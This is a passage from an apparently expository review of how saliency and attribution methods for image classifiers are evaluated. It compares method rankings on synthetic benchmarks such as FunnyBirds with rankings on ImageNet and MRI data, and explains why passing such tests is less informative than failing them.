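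Agreement between measures doesn't show that they are right. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map that outperforms leading methods on existing measures. Domeniconi and colleagues made a similar map with the value 0.5 at every pixel except two. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, it did about as well as real methods on one widely used measure and on another that combines three measures, but it scored low on a careful deletion test. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, warns that removal tests also depend on the size of the removed regions, the replacement pixels and the class whose score the test records.

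### From cartoon birds to photographs

The closest comparison between synthetic and natural images uses the same methods and the same three network designs on FunnyBirds and ImageNet. Its scores are rank correlations between each method's attributions and the measured effect of changing parts or patches of the image.

| Method | FunnyBirds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.302 | 0.179 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.271 | 0.242 |
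| A variant of integrated gradients | 0.200 | 0.295 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.197 | 0.341 |

The four methods rank in exactly the opposite order on FunnyBirds and ImageNet, which the You paper doesn't discuss. But this doesn't prove that rankings on synthetic images fail to carry over, because the two tests differed in more than their images. The FunnyBirds test replaced parts of a bird with inpainting or texture, while the ImageNet test blanked out squares of a fixed grid.

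Another of You's experiments suggests that the reversal may depend more on whether the test removes parts or squares than on whether the birds are real. It measured the effect of removing outlined object parts from photographs in the PartImageNet dataset. RISE scored 0.299 and integrated gradients 0.289, a difference within the margin of error but closer to the FunnyBirds result than to the ImageNet one. On a much larger network, integrated gradients scored 0.213 on these photographs and DeepLIFT 0.068, the same order as on FunnyBirds.

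The network's design also affected the scores, much more than the choice between integrated gradients and its variant did. On all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, integrated gradients scored 0.40 on VGG16 but only 0.12 on a vision transformer, while the variant scored 0.49 and 0.14.

Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, kept the planted objects the same and changed only the background. They added two small dark circles, as artificial lesions, to half of their images. The background was smooth random noise in one dataset and real MRI brain scans in the other. They trained networks to detect the lesions, reaching an average accuracy of 98% on noise and 94% on scans, then compared saliency maps from eight methods with the lesions' positions.

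The plain gradient did fairly well on both backgrounds. One version of layer-wise relevance propagation did better on the brain scans, while PatternNet, a relative of the Pattern method, did better on noise. Guided backpropagation mostly reproduced the background on both. A ranking from the noise images would therefore have been partly wrong for the scans, even though the lesions were identical.

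Some of the difference may come from the networks. A lesion darkens whatever is behind it, so a network has to distinguish it from naturally dark tissue, and may do this by comparing it with its surroundings. A network trained on scans might use those surroundings differently from one trained on noise. Budding and colleagues compared all the maps with the lesions alone, so a difference in scores could come from the method's accuracy, from what the network uses, or from both.

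### When a failure carries over

Yang and Kim argued that a method that fails BAM's easy test is likely to fail harder ones. Kim and colleagues described SMERF's scores as roughly "an optimistic upper bound" on performance in more complicated settings, and their results with stadium photographs as backgrounds fit this. But one version of layer-wise relevance propagation did better on brain scans than on noise, so a more realistic background doesn't always lower a method's score.

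A method that fails on a benchmark will fail in the same way on an ordinary network only if the cause of the failure is also present there. Sometimes the cause is in the method's formula, as when a black baseline prevents integrated gradients from crediting black pixels. When a benchmark reveals a fault of this kind, the fault also applies to photographs.

Grad-CAM's failure on DiFull is different. In the earlier example, a feature had the value 2 in the top left and bottom right cells, and Grad-CAM gave 0.2 to both, although only the top left cell was connected to the score. An ordinary ResNet averages each feature over all positions before computing the class score. If the feature's weight is 0.4, the score is 0.4 × (2 + 0 + 0 + 2)/4 = 0.4, and each of the two cells contributes the 0.2 that Grad-CAM gives it.

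The same map is therefore wrong for DiFull and right for the ordinary network. Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients over positions loses nothing at the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, where the gradient is the same at every position. At an earlier layer, or in a network without a ResNet's final average pooling, the gradients can differ and the fault can reappear. Grad-CAM users can check a ResNet for this fault without a reference explanation, by comparing the gradients at different positions.

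Other causes depend on what a network learned, and the same planted data can lead different models to learn different things. You trained five types of model on tables in which a change of context was supposed to reverse the effect of one feature. The effect reversed in 82% of cases for random forests and 74% for a small neural network. In logistic regression it never reversed and usually disappeared. An explanation method's failure to show a reversal would therefore count against the method only for models that had learned the reversal.

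Some tests already use ordinary networks, so their results don't need to transfer from artificial data. One is the randomisation check by Adebayo and colleagues, who concluded that methods that fail it are unsuitable for tasks such as debugging a model. Clark and colleagues also trained networks without watermarks, and maps still highlighted the watermark in them. Training on planted marks can't explain that result, although those networks did respond to the watermark.

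### Why passing shows less than failing

Passing a test gives little information if bad methods often pass it too. Suppose that 30% of methods are reliable on photographs, and that a reliable method passes a planted-object test 95% of the time while an unreliable one passes 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a method is reliable rises from 30% to 40% if it passes, and falls to 5% if it fails.

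These numbers assume that reliable methods rarely fail the test. Suppose instead that some feature of the synthetic network, such as an unusually steep colour detector, causes failures that never occur with photographs, so that reliable methods also pass only 60% of the time. A failure then leaves the probability unchanged at 30%. How informative a failure is therefore depends on how often methods that work on ordinary networks would also fail.

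Researchers can't measure these pass rates because they don't know which methods are correct on photographs. A direct test of transfer would compare each method's score on planted objects with its accuracy on photographs, but measuring that accuracy requires a reference explanation, and none exists for photographs.

Comparing the benchmark ranking with a deletion test on photographs doesn't settle whether the ranking holds for ordinary networks. Duan and colleagues combined their deletion results into an overall ranking, with gradient times input first, integrated gradients second and guided backpropagation sixth of eight. The first two also did much better than guided backpropagation on the network with logical rules. This agreement may not show that the ranking carries over, because Picard and colleagues showed that, for linear models, deletion tests that replace features with zero favour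 gradient times input and integrated gradients. If Duan and colleagues used zero as the replacement, both rankings could reflect the same definition of "absent".

Domeniconi and colleagues used synthetic images less directly, to decide which evaluation measures to trust, and then applied those measures to photographs. Their approach depends on whether a measure's accuracy carries over to photographs, rather than whether a method's score does. ARCC beat its own deletion test on the planted shapes but not on FunnyBirds, so the ranking of the measures also changed with the images.
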